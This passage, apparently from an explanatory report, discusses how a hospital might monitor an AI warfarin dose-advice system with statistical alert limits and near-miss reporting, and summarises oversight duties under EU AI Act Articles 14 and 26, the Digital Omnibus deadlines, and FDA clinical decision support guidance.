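Suppose the hospital's AI begins to recommend warfarin doses that are 10% too high for older patients. Each dose is within the usual range, so none raises an alert. But the hospital also runs 400 clotting tests a month on patients taking warfarin, and normally about 32 show that the blood is clotting too slowly. If the hospital sets a limit of 45 such results, the count will exceed it by chance about one month in a hundred. If the AI's doses push the average up to 48, the hospital will probably find out within a month or two. When the count exceeds the limit, a notice should go to the people who maintain the model.

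A limit based only on change would allow whatever harm existed when the monitoring began. For example, a system that has always missed 10 errors a day would never trigger it. The hospital therefore also needs a fixed limit on the number of missed errors.

The same monitoring should also cover near misses. Gomez and colleagues criticise laws that require reporting only after harm is confirmed, because the developer may see the danger but never learn what followed. In the hospital, a pharmacist who stops a morphine dose ten times too high has prevented the harm but hasn't fixed the fault that produced the dose.

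In one of the three incidents that led to no response, OpenAI's internal systems had allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The criteria excluded the case because AI hadn't caused the shooting and was only a possible means of detecting it. A hospital would make the same mistake if its incident form had a field for whether the AI caused the harm but none for whether an alert should have prevented it.

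The stress test is small. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A hospital that buys its dose-advice system is a deployer. The strictest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

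According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias does not always prevent it, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistan trial did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. For example, a pharmacist who has 135 alerts and time to check only 70 may be fully aware of the bias and still approve doses without checking them.

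The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A hospital would need more than six months of logs to compare this winter with the last one, so it may want to keep them longer if data protection law allows.

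These duties don't apply yet because a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) contains the dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14 |
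| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

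A dose-advice system that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would probably fall under the 2028 date. Under Article 111, systems already on the market before their date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The article doesn't define a significant change, so it is unclear whether a new model version with different confidence scores would count.

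Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a system to raise alerts, and neither sets a threshold, a limit on alerts per person, or a minimum precision or catch rate. Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because the Act covers uses from border control to medicine and no single alert rate would suit them all. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying both articles, and those guidelines could be more specific.

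### What the FDA's guidance covers

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. The current version dates from 29 January, and most of it is non-binding advice. Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

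Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but software that estimates the chance of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote for high-risk patients is a device, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. Similarly, notices about drug interactions can be exempt, but an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device.

The hospital's AI is a borderline case because it recommends one dose, which could count as a specific treatment output. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception might cover a standard laxative dose, but warfarin often has several reasonable doses. An alert about an emergency drug would probably fail the independent review test because the decision is urgent. The guidance doesn't define "urgent" in minutes, although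 one of its examples treats a prediction about the next 24 hours as a device function.

For exempt software, the guidance recommends telling clinicians how the developers tested it and noting any missing data. It doesn't recommend a calibrated confidence score on each recommendation, a threshold for review or a count of overrides after launch. Software that is a device falls under other FDA rules, which this guidance doesn't set out. A hospital that buys an exempt system therefore can't assume that a regulator has checked its alerts, and should ask the supplier for the replay results before running a replay itself.
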